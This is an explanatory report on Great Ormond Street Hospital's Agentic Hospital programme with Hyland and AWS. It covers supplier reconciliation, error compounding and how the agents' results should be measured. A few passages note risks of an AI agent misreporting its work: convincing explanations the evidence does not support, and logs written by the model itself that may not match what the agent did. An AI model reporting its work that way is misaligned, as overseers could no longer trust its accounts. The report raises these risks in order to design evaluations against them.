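# Great Ormond Street Hospital's programme to test AI agents in hospital work

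## What Great Ormond Street Hospital has announced

Agentic Hospital is a 15-month programme to build AI agents and test them on the everyday work of Great Ormond Street Hospital (GOSH), a children's hospital in central London. An AI agent is a system in which an AI model uses software tools to pursue a goal over several steps, choosing each step based on what it finds. GOSH announced the programme on 24 November 2026 with two American companies: Hyland, which makes document management software, and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. NHS England, which oversees the health service in England, is providing funding. The first agents will do administrative work alongside the staff who already do it by hand.

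The hospital opened in 1852. It treats around 750 children a day, including some with rare and complex conditions, and has more than 200 clinical trials under way, according to Robinson's *GOSH & AWS Partner to Advance AI in Paediatric Healthcare* (2026).

Most public information about the programme comes from a single press release, Hyland's *Great Ormond Street Hospital announces first-of-its-kind agentic AI programme* (2026). Amazon posted the same text that day. Targeted News Service, which logs announcements by companies and governments, recorded the Amazon version with Hyland's Cleveland dateline still on it. Two later trade press articles, ICT&health's *NHS hospital explores the future of agentic AI* (2026) and Robinson's *AWS, GOSH & Hyland Partner on Agentic AI Hospital Initiative* (2026), print the same statement by Shankar Sridharan, GOSH's chief clinical information officer, word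 for word. So when several outlets agree about the partners' roles, the funding or the expected benefits, they are mostly repeating the partners' own account. The claim that the programme is the first of its kind in an NHS hospital also comes only from the partners, and whether it is true depends largely on which programmes count as the same kind.

### Agents, chatbots and fixed rules

Hospitals have used automation for decades, and many of their staff have used chatbots since about 2023. An agent differs from both, as an invented example shows. A family texts the hospital to say their daughter can't come to Thursday's clinic and to ask if she could come the week after, once she has had her scan.

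Fixed-rule automation follows instructions a programmer wrote in advance. The booking system looks for the word "cancel", frees the Thursday slot and sends a standard reply. It has no rule for the scan, so that part of the message waits for a clerk, or nobody deals with it.

Generative AI produces text, images or other content on request, but does not itself act in other systems. A clerk can paste the family's message into a chatbot and get back a clear, friendly reply, in Polish if the family prefers. The clerk still has to look up the scan, find a free appointment and book it.

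With an agent, the clerk gives it the goal of rebooking this child. The agent reads the message, looks up the scan in the radiology system, and finds that it is ten days later than the family thought. It therefore ignores "the week after", searches for a clinic in the following fortnight, and finds one. If there had been none, it would have passed the case to the clerk with a note of what it had tried. Nobody wrote these steps beforehand, and they would have been different for another family.

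The software vendor Infor makes the same distinction between older rule-based systems, generative AI and agents, and adds that agents can have very different degrees of autonomy, with some keeping a person in the loop. In the invented case, the hospital could let the agent book the appointment or only propose one, and the risk would be quite different. At GOSH the agents are to work "within predefined rules and safeguards", as ICT&health put it, so fixed rules will still limit what the new system can do. The hospital must choose how much the agents may do within those limits, and that choice may well change between the trial and any later use.

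### Who does what

The programme is run by DRIVE (Data Research, Innovation and Virtual Environments), GOSH's in-house centre for digital projects. Great Ormond Street Hospital's *8 years of advancing care through data and innovation* (2026) lists the unit's achievements, including secure data access for 500 research projects, a dedicated AI team, and an analytics unit that has helped to free around 100 inpatient beds a month, with a projected benefit of £3.2 million a year. These are the hospital's own figures, and the summary does not explain how it calculated the number of beds.

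DRIVE's past work closest to the new programme is on AI scribes, which are programs that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note or letter. DRIVE led an evaluation of them in London across 17,000 consultations, and GOSH now uses them throughout its outpatient clinics. DRIVE's staff have also written software that extracts usable information from reports and other untidy text, which is much of what an agent has to do with paperwork.

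Robinson says the hospital brought in two companies for specialist skills that would be difficult and costly to develop alone. Hyland is working with GOSH teams to design and build the platform the agents run on. The platform uses Hyland's commercial document system, which sits on AWS infrastructure. AWS contributes technical guidance and cloud credits, which customers spend on AWS services instead of cash.

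The division of labour is sensible, but both companies stand to gain from a good result. Jitesh Ghai, Hyland's chief executive, has already called the project "a blueprint that demonstrates how agentic AI can operate safely", though the agents have yet to show anything. GOSH's one-line summary is more careful and more accurate. It says the hospital is "exploring how agentic AI could be safely developed and deployed", which leaves open the possibility that it will find agents aren't worth the trouble.

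Besides the post at GOSH, Sridharan is NHS England's national clinical lead for artificial intelligence, and was clinical director of DRIVE when the unit launched, according to Digitalisation World's *Revolutionising how technology is used in hospitals*. Sridharan therefore has ties to the unit that runs the trial, the hospital that hosts it and the national body that helps to pay for it. If the trial produces useful standards, Sridharan will know them first-hand and be in a position to spread them, and Sridharan names governance, evidence of value and standards as the programme's aims. However, the national lead for AI would also be a natural person to question a hospital's claims about its own agents, and here the national lead works for the hospital. This doesn't imply that Sridharan took part in the funding decision, but findings from an evaluator outside GOSH, NHS England and the two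 companies would carry much more weight than findings from within.

### Dates and money

Robinson says the programme will run until October 2027. Fifteen months from the announcement would end in February 2028. If both published figures are right, the programme began around August 2026, and the partners announced it in roughly its fourth month, with about eleven months left.

That affects how much evidence the trial can gather. In late November, Hyland said the programme "will develop" tools and run them alongside the manual process, so some of the remaining eleven months must go on building, connecting and checking the software. Suppliers commonly send statements once a month, so even an agent that started work on the day of the announcement would process only about eleven from each supplier before the programme ended. A large hospital has many suppliers, so the total number of documents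 could still be fairly large. But the period includes only one financial year-end, and a tool that started in summer would miss it.

Robinson does not say how much the NHS funding or the AWS credits are worth, so readers cannot work out from that report how the cost is split between the public and the companies.

The credits will make it harder to tell whether the agents save money. Running an agent costs money every time it reads a document or calls on an AI model, and the credits will cover at least part of that cost during the trial. A hospital that adopted the same agents afterwards would pay all of it. Any saving that the partners report in 2027 will therefore make the agents look cheaper than they are unless it accounts for the normal price of the computing and Hyland's usual charge for its platform.

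### Where the agents start

GOSH has chosen to start with two administrative applications rather than put agents into clinical work straight away, according to ICT&health. The first is supplier reconciliation, which means comparing a supplier's statement of what it is owed with the hospital's own records and explaining every difference. The hospital will test the agents in phases and in real hospital settings, beginning with administrative functions such as finance, according to Telecompaper's *GOSH launches 'Agentic Hospital' project with AWS, Hyland*. It intends to judge the tools' accuracy, reliability and effect on operations before considering wider use.

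As part of its phased plan, the hospital is considering a later move into clinical work but has not committed to it.

The case for starting in the finance office is strong. If an agent misses an invoice, staff can usually correct the error the following month, and no child is harmed. Staff can check the agent's answers by seeing whether a payment appears in the hospital's records. The work is also dull, and staff would presumably be glad to lose it.

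The drawback of this caution is that the hospital will learn rather little about using agents in wards and clinics from success in accounts. Reconciliation involves amounts, dates and reference numbers. Much clinical work depends on incomplete information about a particular child, when waiting can do harm and there is sometimes no agreed right answer even afterwards. The accuracy figures will not carry over to clinical work, but the governance might, meaning the permissions, the records of what an agent did and the routines for handing a case to a person.

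The programme's name is much broader than its contents. Ghai speaks of tools that can do real work "across an entire institution, not just one department at a time", but GOSH has described two office tasks as the starting point. The programme may well produce a platform that could serve the whole hospital, though a trial that begins in accounts and has until October can't provide evidence that agents work throughout it.

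### Why these partners

GOSH already knew both companies. Healthcare Digital's *Great Ormond Street Hospital, London joins forces with Hyland Healthcare* describes its earlier choice of Hyland's OnBase software to manage documents and cases, with a full link to the electronic patient record made by the American company Epic. GOSH has used the Epic record since 2018. An agent's usefulness depends on which documents it can reach, and setting up safe access to old systems often takes longer than getting the AI model to do something clever. A supplier that has already connected its software to the hospital's records therefore has a large advantage over a new one.

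It's a good practical reason to pick Hyland, but it isn't evidence that Hyland's agents do the work better than a rival's would. A trial that compares one platform with the manual process will not show whether they do.

GOSH had previously won an AWS Imagine Grant to develop an AI tool for wrist fractures in children. It was the only hospital outside North America to receive the funding, according to Great Ormond Street Hospital's *GOSH only hospital outside of North America to receive innovation funding award*. The team, led by the radiologist Susan Shelmerdine, wants the tool to detect and classify the fracture, match treatment recommendations to current guidelines, and draft the radiology report and referral letter. GOSH's work with AWS therefore already includes clinical uses of AI, which the agent programme leaves for later.

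In early November 2026 AWS and GOSH signed a broader agreement. Telecompaper's *AWS signs collaboration agreement with Great Ormond Street Hospital* gives its formal name, the Strategic Collaboration Agreement. Two weeks before the Agentic Hospital announcement, Robinson reported that leaders from both organisations jointly govern the agreement, which runs to 2030 and covers clinical care, operations, research and education. Shiren Patel, GOSH's head of innovation technology and data research, told Robinson that the hospital wanted the skills and governance "to evaluate and adopt new technologies effectively".

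If Agentic Hospital's fifteen months began in the summer, the programme was running before the new agreement between GOSH and AWS became public. Their older relationship explains the choice of AWS better than the new agreement does. When the programme ends in October 2027, the agreement will still have about three years to run (a little over two if it stops at the start of 2030), which makes it easier to keep using the agents than to drop them.

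An internal audit compared digital and AI capabilities at 22 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals, and found GOSH "significantly ahead", according to the hospital's own account in HTN's *Great Ormond Street Hospital for Children shares digital achievements*. If that is right, a trial at GOSH could show whether agents can work at all, but success there would be weak evidence that they will work in an ordinary hospital. A trust with older records, no AI team and no existing link between its documents and its other systems would have to do a lot of work that GOSH finished years ago. Hyland's plan would need a second trial at a less well-equipped hospital before it could be called a "blueprint".

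### The programme and the hospital's own AI strategy

GOSH published its first AI strategy in 2025, covering the years to 2028. In the foreword, Matthew Shaw, then the hospital's chief executive, wrote that AI was not ready to make decisions autonomously. The hospital, now led by Karl Munslow-Ong, is building systems designed to choose their own next step, which at first sight seems inconsistent with the strategy.

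Other parts of the strategy point towards the programme. *An AI Strategy for GOSH 2025 2028* lists improving non-clinical workflows among the hospital's priorities, along with governance and trust. The hospital also wanted commercial partnerships, according to HTN's *GOSH AI strategy outlines roadmap for AI implementation and priorities*. The strategy is less consistent on autonomy than Shaw's sentence suggests. In the hospital's *Our AI Strategy for 2025*, the general definition of AI includes systems that "make decisions with minimal human intervention", which is close to what the foreword warns against.

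Whether the programme conflicts with Shaw's warning in the foreword depends on which decisions the warning covers. An agent reading a supplier's statement makes a minor decision when it chooses which invoice to open first, and nobody could reasonably object to that. Deciding that the hospital owes the money is more serious. But in the trial, staff still do the same work and the hospital relies on their results, so an agent can reach the wrong conclusion without the hospital acting on it. If the warning is about decisions the hospital acts on, the programme is compatible with it. The trial is also a fair way to find out whether the warning still holds, since "not ready" was a judgement about the technology of 2025 and may be out of date.

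GOSH will face a difficulty after the trial. Robinson describes agents that will understand and complete tasks "from start to finish", and Sridharan expects them to free up capacity for staff. But an agent that runs beside the existing process saves no time, because staff still do all the work. It saves time only once staff stop repeating some of its work, and for that part they then rely on its conclusion without reaching it themselves. GOSH could have a member of staff approve every result, which would be consistent with Shaw's position but save less time. Or it could let the agent settle simple cases alone, which would save more time, but it would then have to say openly that its position has changed since 2025. The hospital has to choose in October 2027, when the strategy will still be in force.

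## How an AI agent reconciles a supplier's account

The agents' first task at GOSH is supplier reconciliation, a routine check a finance department makes on its own bookkeeping. The agents are to match supplier statements with invoices and identify discrepancies, according to ICT&health.

### How a clerk does it

The paperwork starts long before the supplier's statement, when the hospital sends a purchase order for something a ward needs, such as gloves. The order fixes the items, quantity and price. When the supplier delivers, staff record what arrived. A clerk then compares the supplier's invoice with the order and the delivery record, because the hospital should pay only for goods it ordered and received, at the price it agreed. If all three match, the clerk enters the invoice in the purchase ledger, the hospital's running record of what it owes each supplier.

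Accountants call this a three-way match, and it deals with one invoice at a time. It can't reveal an invoice that never reached the finance office, since there is nothing to compare. The supplier's statement can. It lists the invoices, payments and credit notes on the supplier's side of the account. (A credit note reduces the bill, for example because the hospital sent some of the goods back.)

The clerk ticks off the lines that agree and looks into the rest. Some differences need no correction. If the hospital paid on 30 June and the supplier drew up its statement that morning, the payment will be in the ledger but not on the statement, and the difference will have gone by the end of July. Others are mistakes, which either side may have made. For a missing invoice, the clerk asks the supplier for a copy, looks for the order and the delivery record, and enters the invoice only if the hospital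 received the goods. The clerk has to remove a duplicate invoice from the ledger before the hospital pays it twice. If the supplier charged the wrong price, the clerk disputes the invoice and waits for a credit note. A careful clerk also writes down what they found, because a colleague may have to take over the query six weeks later.

Reconciling supplier statements by hand is slow, and putting it off does no serious immediate harm. Liberata's *Supplier Statement Reconciliation*, a sales page for an automated service, describes the manual job as "often pushed down the priority list", leading to missed credits and duplicate payments. Liberata has an obvious reason to say this, and its claim to process statements 15 times faster than people do is advertising, but the remark about priorities is plausible. If GOSH's finance team checks the big suppliers every month and the small ones when there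 is time, much of an agent's value may come from checking statements that nobody reads now, which could save the hospital money even if the clerks work the same hours.

### A worked example

The following example is invented. A supplier's statement lists four invoices and a credit note and comes to £7,200. The hospital's ledger shows £8,020 owed to the same supplier.

| Document | Supplier's statement | Hospital's ledger | Ledger minus statement |
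|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice 101 | £2,000 | £2,000 | £0 |
| Invoice 102 | £1,500 | £3,000 (two entries of £1,500) | +£1,500 |
| Invoice 103 | £900 | no entry | −£900 |
| Invoice 104 | £3,200 | £3,020 | −£180 |
| Credit note | −£400 | no entry | +£400 |
| Total | £7,200 | £8,020 | +£820 |

Four mistakes produce the £820 gap. The second entry for invoice 102 makes the ledger £1,500 too high, and the missing credit note adds another £400. The missing invoice 103 lowers it by £900. Someone typed £3,020 instead of £3,200 for invoice 104, which lowers it by a further £180. The total is 1,500 + 400 − 900 − 180 = £820.

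The gap between the two totals is much smaller than the mistakes behind it, which add up to £2,980 ignoring plus and minus signs. If invoice 103 had been for £1,720 instead of £900, the totals would have matched exactly, with all four mistakes still in the ledger. A clerk or an agent that compared only the totals would then have passed the account, and the hospital could have paid invoice 102 twice.

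The table doesn't prove the supplier is right, either. The hospital owes the £900 only if the goods arrived. If there is no record of a delivery, the ledger may be correct, and the supplier should change its statement. For invoice 104, the clerk should check the order as well as the invoice, because if the agreed price was £3,020, the supplier has overcharged. The example assumes the documents support the supplier on every line, so once the clerk has made the four corrections, the ledger also comes to £7,200.

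### The agent's version, step by step

An agent starts with the same two lists and has to reach the same four explanations. The sequence here is typical for such a task, but GOSH's design may divide the work differently.

The agent first reads the supplier's statement and extracts the lines. Statements arrive as PDFs, spreadsheets and scans of paper, and their layouts vary. Some suppliers put credits in brackets, for example, while others give them a separate column. The agent has to turn all of these into one standard table that shows each line's document number, date and amount, and whether the amount is a charge or a credit. AI models do this much better than fixed rules, because a rule that takes the amount from the fourth column fails as soon as a supplier adds a column.

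A ready-trained document-reading model is sometimes a better choice for reading invoices than a large language model, the kind behind chatbots. Version 1, an IT services company, describes a system at Barts, an NHS trust in east London, that uses document-reading models by default and generative models only for complex supplier formats. The system gives every field a confidence score, a number for how likely the reading is to be correct. Invoices with high scores move through review faster, and the rest go to staff with the context already assembled. This is Version 1's description of its own product, and the scores are useful only if they are accurate. Of the fields that score 95%, about 95 in 100 should be right. A hospital can test this only by checking some of the high-scoring fields as well as the doubtful ones.

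The agent can also check its reading of the statement by adding up the lines. In the example, the four invoices less the credit note must come to the statement's total of £7,200. If the agent had read the credit note as a charge, the lines would have come to £8,000, and it would have had to reread the page. Ordinary code should do this sum because it costs almost nothing to run, gives the same answer every time and leaves a calculation that an auditor can repeat, although a current language model would almost certainly add five figures correctly too.

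Next, the agent fetches the matching ledger entries and, where necessary, the invoices, orders and delivery records behind them. For invoice 101, it looks up the number. Invoice 102 is harder. Accounting software commonly rejects a second entry with the same supplier and number, so the two entries probably differ slightly. Perhaps one clerk typed "102" and another "INV/102". A search for the exact number would find one entry of £1,500, and the account would appear to match. A simple rule that strips prefixes and leading zeros would find both. A language model can help with odder cases, such as an invoice that someone filed under its order number, but it may pair two documents that merely look alike.

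HCL Software's public technical documentation, *Procurement Reconciliation Agent*, describes a comparable agent. One component extracts the invoice number, order number and quantity from PDF invoices, a second retrieves the purchase order, and a third retrieves the delivery data. Each passes on its results as structured data. An optional engine can then compare the three sets and flag mismatches for a person to validate. HCL's agent performs the three-way match, checking invoices against orders and deliveries, whereas GOSH has chosen the statement check. But separating data extraction from comparison would suit GOSH's task equally well.

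Once both sides are in tables, rules should compare them, since the comparison is just subtraction. The hospital sets a tolerance, the largest difference it will ignore, so that nobody chases a few pence of rounding. The £180 error is about 5.6% of £3,200, so a tolerance of 10% would let it through and a tolerance of 5% would catch it. A hospital can set one limit as a percentage and another in pounds, and flag any difference that exceeds either. Managers should fix these limits in advance, because if a language model decided in each case what was close enough, nobody could say afterwards what standard the hospital had applied.

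A hospital that wanted only matching and flagging could probably get most of it without an agent, so comparing the agent with manual work alone will not show how much it adds to simpler automation. The *NCL ICB case study*, from the NHS finance services supplier NHS SBS, describes two such automations at the body that plans NHS services in north central London, the area that includes GOSH. One reconciles financial reports every day, flags discrepancies for review and prepares the reconciliation file for the next reporting period. The other reads invoices, then extracts and categorises the main financial data. This too is a supplier's account of its own work, and internal financial reports are tidier than the documents hundreds of suppliers send.

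Any advantage the agent has comes from explaining the differences. Some are easy to explain without it. When a typist swaps two neighbouring digits, the error is always a multiple of nine. The difference of 180 on invoice 104 is 9 × 20, so a rule can suggest a typing error and call up the original to confirm it.

Invoice 103 takes more searching. Suppose the agent finds nothing in the finance team's mailbox. It then checks the delivery records, finds a delivery from this supplier in the right week, and gets the order number from it. The order is for £900 of dressings. The correspondence about the order includes an email in which a ward manager asked the supplier to send the bill straight to the ward, so finance probably never received it. Fixed rules could not have followed that route, which also depended on understanding a hastily written email.

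Explaining the differences is also the step where a language model can do the most damage, because it can write a convincing explanation whether or not the evidence supports it. A clerk with forty accounts to review may well accept an explanation because it is well written. The hospital can reduce this risk by requiring the agent to attach a document to every explanation and allowing it to answer "unexplained". Even then, a consistent set of documents does not prove that an invoice is genuine.

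The agent then proposes an action or escalates the case to a member of staff. In the example, it could propose removing the second entry for invoice 102, correcting invoice 104 to £3,200, entering the credit note and asking the supplier for a copy of invoice 103. Rules should send certain cases to staff whatever the agent concludes, such as any difference above a set sum or any explanation without a document. The agent's uncertainty can be a further reason to escalate, but it shouldn't be the only one, because an agent may misread a page without being uncertain about it.

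The software keeps an audit log throughout. For invoice 103, the log should record the searches, the delivery record and email that the agent opened, the action it proposed, the time of each step and the version of the AI model. Ordinary software should make these entries as the events happen. If the language model wrote the log at the end, the log would be generated text and might not match what the agent had done.

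### What the announced components do

Robinson names three products in GOSH's platform. Hyland's Content Innovation Cloud gives the agents access to documents and other information. Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service that offers AI models from several companies, lets the team choose a different model for each task. Hyland's AI Control Tower is used to oversee and audit what the agents do.

In the worked example, the Content Innovation Cloud would do much of the reading and fetching. In March, Hyland (2026) announced two healthcare products that run on the platform, one for medical records and one for billing correspondence. Both extract data from documents such as faxes and emails. Although the billing product deals with money that hospitals expect to receive and GOSH's first task concerns money that it owes, the reading is much the same. A month earlier, Hyland (2026) had promised to turn "unstructured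 clinical, financial, and administrative data into actionable insights". The phrase is marketing, but it confirms that the company intends the platform to handle financial paperwork.

More detail is available about OnBase, the Hyland document system that GOSH chose some years ago. Hyland's *OnBase*, an entry on the British government's online marketplace for IT services, describes an interface that lets other software store, search for, retrieve and modify documents. A reconciliation agent needs to search for and retrieve documents but not to modify them, so a cautious hospital would withhold that permission. Hyland promises that OnBase enforces the customer's access lists and keeps a full audit trail. It says the interface does not come with a test environment, so a customer would have to arrange its own or try new software on the live system. These are the company's own statements, and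 the newer platform may differ.

GOSH's experience with OnBase may help less than it seems. Healthcare Digital described the original installation, which was due to launch with the Epic patient record in April 2019, as covering patient information and an archive of medical images. Supplier reconciliation depends instead on the purchase ledger and the ordering system. A link to patient records doesn't help with that, and ideally the finance agents would have no access to those records. The partners may therefore have to build the most important connection for the first task largely from scratch.

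The choice of models on Bedrock is useful because the steps differ so much in difficulty. A small, cheap model may be enough to read a clean statement, with a stronger one for cases like invoice 103. The team could also replace a model when a better one came out, which in 2026 happens every few weeks. But a new model may make different mistakes, so if GOSH switches partway through the trial, it shouldn't average the accuracy figures from before and after unless it also runs the earlier statements through the new model.

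Hyland introduced the Control Tower on 1 June 2026, less than six months before GOSH announced its programme, along with tools for coordinating several agents (ECM Connection, *Hyland Launches Next Wave Of AI Platform Innovations*, 2026). Hyland describes the Control Tower's purpose as control, observability and operational oversight. In a finance office, this should mean that a clerk can open the log for invoice 103 and find the ward manager's email, and that a supervisor can stop an agent that is going wrong.

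GOSH also needs to keep the logs for the whole of the 15-month programme. Hyland says in its OnBase entry that it keeps system logs for at least 12 months and lets customers decide how long to keep records of user activity. If the Control Tower works in a similar way, GOSH should choose a period well beyond the minimum, because with a 12-month limit the earliest logs would be deleted before the programme ended.

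In the June announcement, Hyland was already using the name Agentic Hospital for a set of clinical and administrative agents that it projected would assemble referrals up to five times faster. It also had a "ready-to-deploy" product called Agentic Accounts Payable, which processes and validates invoices and handles those that fail a check. According to ECM Connection, Hyland projected that this product would make invoice processing up to ten times faster, cut the cost per invoice by 60% and pay for itself in six months.

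These numbers are all the vendor's projections, not measurements at GOSH. Processing invoices is also a different job from reconciling statements, though both involve reading documents, fetching records and comparing them. The shared name suggests that GOSH is, at least in part, trying out a product line that Hyland was already marketing. That would help the trial, because the partners would have less to build and could spend more of the 15 months testing.

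### How small errors add up

An agent can be very reliable at each step and still get many accounts wrong. Suppose a task has n steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p. If a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another, the agent gets the whole task right with probability p^n.

The invented account has five lines. If the agent reads, fetches, compares and explains each of them, it takes 20 steps. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of a perfect result is 0.99^20, or about 0.82, so roughly 18 in every 100 such statements would contain at least one mistake. At 95% per step, the agent would get only about 36 in 100 completely right. Longer statements are more likely to contain a mistake. One with fifty lines would take 200 steps, and even at 99% per step the agent would get it completely right only about 13 times in 100, though most of its lines would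 still be correct.

These percentages are illustrative, and real ones have to come from tests. The calculation shows why ordinary code is worth using wherever possible. If code does all five comparisons without error, only 15 uncertain steps remain, and the chance of a perfect result rises from 0.82 to 0.86.

Checks improve the result much more, because they stop early mistakes from carrying through to the end. If checks catch nine out of ten mistakes at every step and the agent corrects them, accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, and the agent gets about 98 statements in 100 completely right. The statement's printed total is a good check, since the amounts will almost never add up to it if one has been misread. Asking a second AI model to check the first is less reliable, because a confusing layout may lead both to make the same mistake.

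Escalation also changes the calculation, because the agent can now get a case right, get it wrong or pass it to staff. Suppose an agent would get 82 of 100 statements right and 18 wrong. If it escalates 15 of the 18, along with 10 of the 82 because it can't always tell which it would get wrong, it settles the other 75 alone and gets 3 of them wrong. Its error rate falls from 18% to 4%, but staff have 25 statements to deal with, 10 of which needed no help. A hospital can make almost any agent look accurate by having it escalate more, so an accuracy figure means little without the share of cases that went to staff.

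Errors aren't independent in practice, even without checks. If a supplier changes its layout and the agent mistakes the running balance for the amount, it will probably do so on every line. Errors then cluster in a few statements, and more of the other statements have no errors than the formula predicts. These clusters are often easy to spot because the total will be far off. Opening the wrong account at the start, perhaps because two suppliers have similar names, is worse because the agent could do every later step correctly and still produce a useless answer.

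### The second administrative task

The other administrative application GOSH is starting with is less clear. Telecompaper mentions "finance content" among the functions the hospital will test first. This suggests the finance office again, and could be another description of the reconciliation work.

If the second task is to organise financial documents, the agent would read each one, decide whether it was a contract, an invoice or a query, attach the supplier's name and the order number, and send it to the right person. It would read documents the same way as in reconciliation, but its mistakes would be harder to find because there would be no statement total to check against. Staff would have to check a sample of the agent's filing, or they would discover a misfiled contract only when they needed it.

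## What running agents alongside staff can and cannot show

GOSH plans to do a parallel run, in which its agents do the same work as its staff at the same time, and the hospital keeps relying on the staff's results. When a supplier's statement arrives, a clerk reconciles it in the usual way while the agent reconciles a copy. Someone then compares the two answers, but only the clerk's can change the ledger or lead to a payment.

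The comparison is fair in one important way, because staff and the agent handle the same cases. If clerks handled January's statements and the agent handled February's, the agent might score better only because February's statements were easier.

The comparison is fair only if neither the clerk nor the agent can see the other's work. A clerk who has seen the agent's list of discrepancies will probably find more of them, and the hospital would then be measuring a clerk with an agent's help. The clerk's work can also affect the agent's result. If a clerk removes a duplicate invoice from the ledger before the agent reads it, the agent will find nothing wrong and will appear to have missed a discrepancy. GOSH can prevent this by saving a copy of the ledger when each statement arrives and giving the agent only that copy.

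GOSH has not published a protocol for measuring the agents' accuracy, reliability and effect on operations, or the results an agent must achieve before it goes live. It has not named an independent evaluator either. It may have settled all of this internally, but the details matter because the same agent can look excellent or mediocre depending on the measure.

### Scoring the agent on 1,000 lines

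As an invented example, suppose the agent checks 1,000 lines of supplier statements, of which 30 contain a discrepancy. It finds 27 of the 30 and wrongly flags 10 other lines.

| | Real discrepancy | No discrepancy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent flags the line | 27 | 10 | 37 |
| Agent passes the line | 3 | 960 | 963 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real discrepancies that the agent finds, here 27 out of 30, or 90%. Precision is the share of the agent's flags that are real, 27 out of 37, or 73%. Overall accuracy is the share of all lines that the agent got right, (27 + 960) ÷ 1,000, or 98.7%.

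An accuracy of 98.7% is less impressive than it sounds, because an agent that never flagged anything would score 97%. It would be right about all 970 correct lines but would find no errors. When nearly every line is correct, accuracy mostly reflects the proportion of correct lines. If the partners announce in 2027 that the agents were 98% accurate and give no other number, readers will not know whether the agents are any good.

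The agent flagged the 10 false alarms, so clerks can rule them out and lose only the time it takes to look. They won't see the 3 missed discrepancies unless they also check the 963 lines the agent passed, which is the work it was supposed to save. A hospital that wants staff to review only the flagged lines should therefore worry more about recall than precision.

Neither measure takes account of money, so GOSH should also report how much of the discrepancies' total value the agent found. If the 27 discrepancies that the agent found came to £9,000 and the 3 it missed came to £21,000, it found 90% of the discrepancies but only 30% of their value.

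Thirty discrepancies are also too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for recall, using Wilson's method, runs from about 74% to 97%, so the agent might miss one discrepancy in four or only one in thirty. With ten times the data, and 270 of 300 discrepancies found in 10,000 lines, the interval would narrow to between 86% and 93%. Both intervals assume that the discrepancies are independent. If 12 of the 30 came from a single supplier with an odd layout, the trial would provide less information than 30 independent discrepancies would, and the interval should be wider.

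### Mistakes too rare to appear

Even if an agent makes no errors in testing, its true error rate could be higher than the result suggests. If the true rate is p, the chance that the agent gets n cases right in a row is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 cases without an error, the true rate could still be about 1%, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, GOSH would need about 30,000 cases without an error.

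An error rate of 1% may be acceptable for small mistakes, but a trial can easily miss rare mistakes that cost a lot. Suppose one line in 5,000 has a combination of circumstances that leads the agent to approve a large invoice the hospital doesn't owe. In a trial of 1,000 lines, there is an 82% chance that no such line comes up and the problem goes undetected.

GOSH could create the rare cases itself. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* requires researchers to document safety tests with difficult inputs, such as scans badly distorted by metal implants, before a tool can influence care. For the finance office, difficult inputs might be a credit note laid out like a charge, a duplicate invoice with a different prefix, or two suppliers with nearly the same name. The hospital would know the right answers because it had planted the errors, and it could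 plant 300 in a month instead of waiting years for them to occur.

Planted errors test only for mistakes that somebody has thought of, though a systematic approach helps. Panagiotis Kouvaros, a scientist at the company Safe Intelligence, described one at a radiology conference covered by AuntMinnieEurope's *RCR*. Kouvaros's lab can prove mathematically that small changes to a picture won't change the answer of an AI model that reads images. It can't do this for agents, which fetch outside data and behave differently from one run to the next, so the lab uses clinical protocols and decision rules to construct cases where an agent is likely to fail. Kouvaros gave the example of an agent that flags a textbook heart attack as urgent but may take it for muscle pain when a patient describes it in other words. The wording of suppliers' emails varies at least as much as that of patients' descriptions.

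### When the clerk is wrong

Every score depends on a reference standard, the answer the evaluator treats as correct. The clerk's result is a poor standard, even though a parallel run makes it easy to get. Clerks make mistakes, and an agent that found something the clerk had overlooked would lose marks.

In the example, suppose the clerks found 24 of the 30 discrepancies and raised no false alarms. The agent found 22 of those 24, plus 5 that the clerks missed. If GOSH takes the clerks' answers as correct, it will count those 5 as false alarms on top of the 10 real ones, and understate the agent's precision as 59% (22 out of 37) instead of 73%. It will also overstate the agent's recall as 92% (22 out of 24) instead of 90%, because the 6 discrepancies that the clerks missed no longer count.

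It would be better for an experienced accountant to rule on every disagreement without knowing which side had raised it. In the example, only the clerks flagged 2 lines and only the agent flagged 15, so there would be only 17 disagreements to review. This review would still miss the one discrepancy that neither side caught, which is among the 961 lines that neither flagged. A random check of 100 of those lines would have only about a one in ten chance of finding it.

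A method ecologists use to count animals they can't see can also estimate how many discrepancies both the clerks and the agent missed. Multiplying the clerks' 24 confirmed finds by the agent's 27, then dividing by the 22 they have in common, gives a total of about 29.5 discrepancies, compared with the 29 they found together. The method works only if a discrepancy that is hard for the clerks is no harder than usual for the agent. That is doubtful, since a badly scanned invoice is hard for anyone to read, so the true number would often be higher than the estimate.

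Two independent checks can find nearly everything. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared people and AI models at picking out relevant studies for a literature review. Two human workflows together found 98.1% of the eligible records. Combining people with AI could match this, but left more records to review.

Even the accountant's ruling could be wrong. In *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents on healthcare administration, two human reviewers judged the same 60 pieces of an agent's work and disagreed on 4 of them (6.7%). If two accountants at GOSH disagreed that often, a gap of two or three percentage points between the agent and the clerks would be weak evidence that either was better.

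### What earlier silent trials found

Hospitals have tested clinical AI with a stricter form of parallel run called a silent trial, or shadow trial, in which the AI system works on live data but staff can't see its output. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for running such trials in pathology, adds that developers shouldn't change the system during the trial. GOSH's parallel run will be a silent trial if the clerks can't see the agents' answers and the partners leave the agents unchanged.

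In a silent trial at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, a model that had done well on past images did no better than chance on new patients. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, tested the model, which uses ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which ones have an obstruction that will need surgery. On past images set aside for testing, it had an AUROC of 0.90. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen obstructed kidney than to a randomly chosen unobstructed one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When the team ran the model silently on 523 kidneys from new patients between August and December 2020, its AUROC was 0.50.

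The model had classified every kidney as obstructed, which gave it 100% recall but made it useless, like the agent that scores 97% by flagging nothing.

The researchers first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than before and more often had the obstruction on the right. Adjusting for age and side hardly helped. The main cause was the file format, since the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC on the same kidneys rose to about 0.85.

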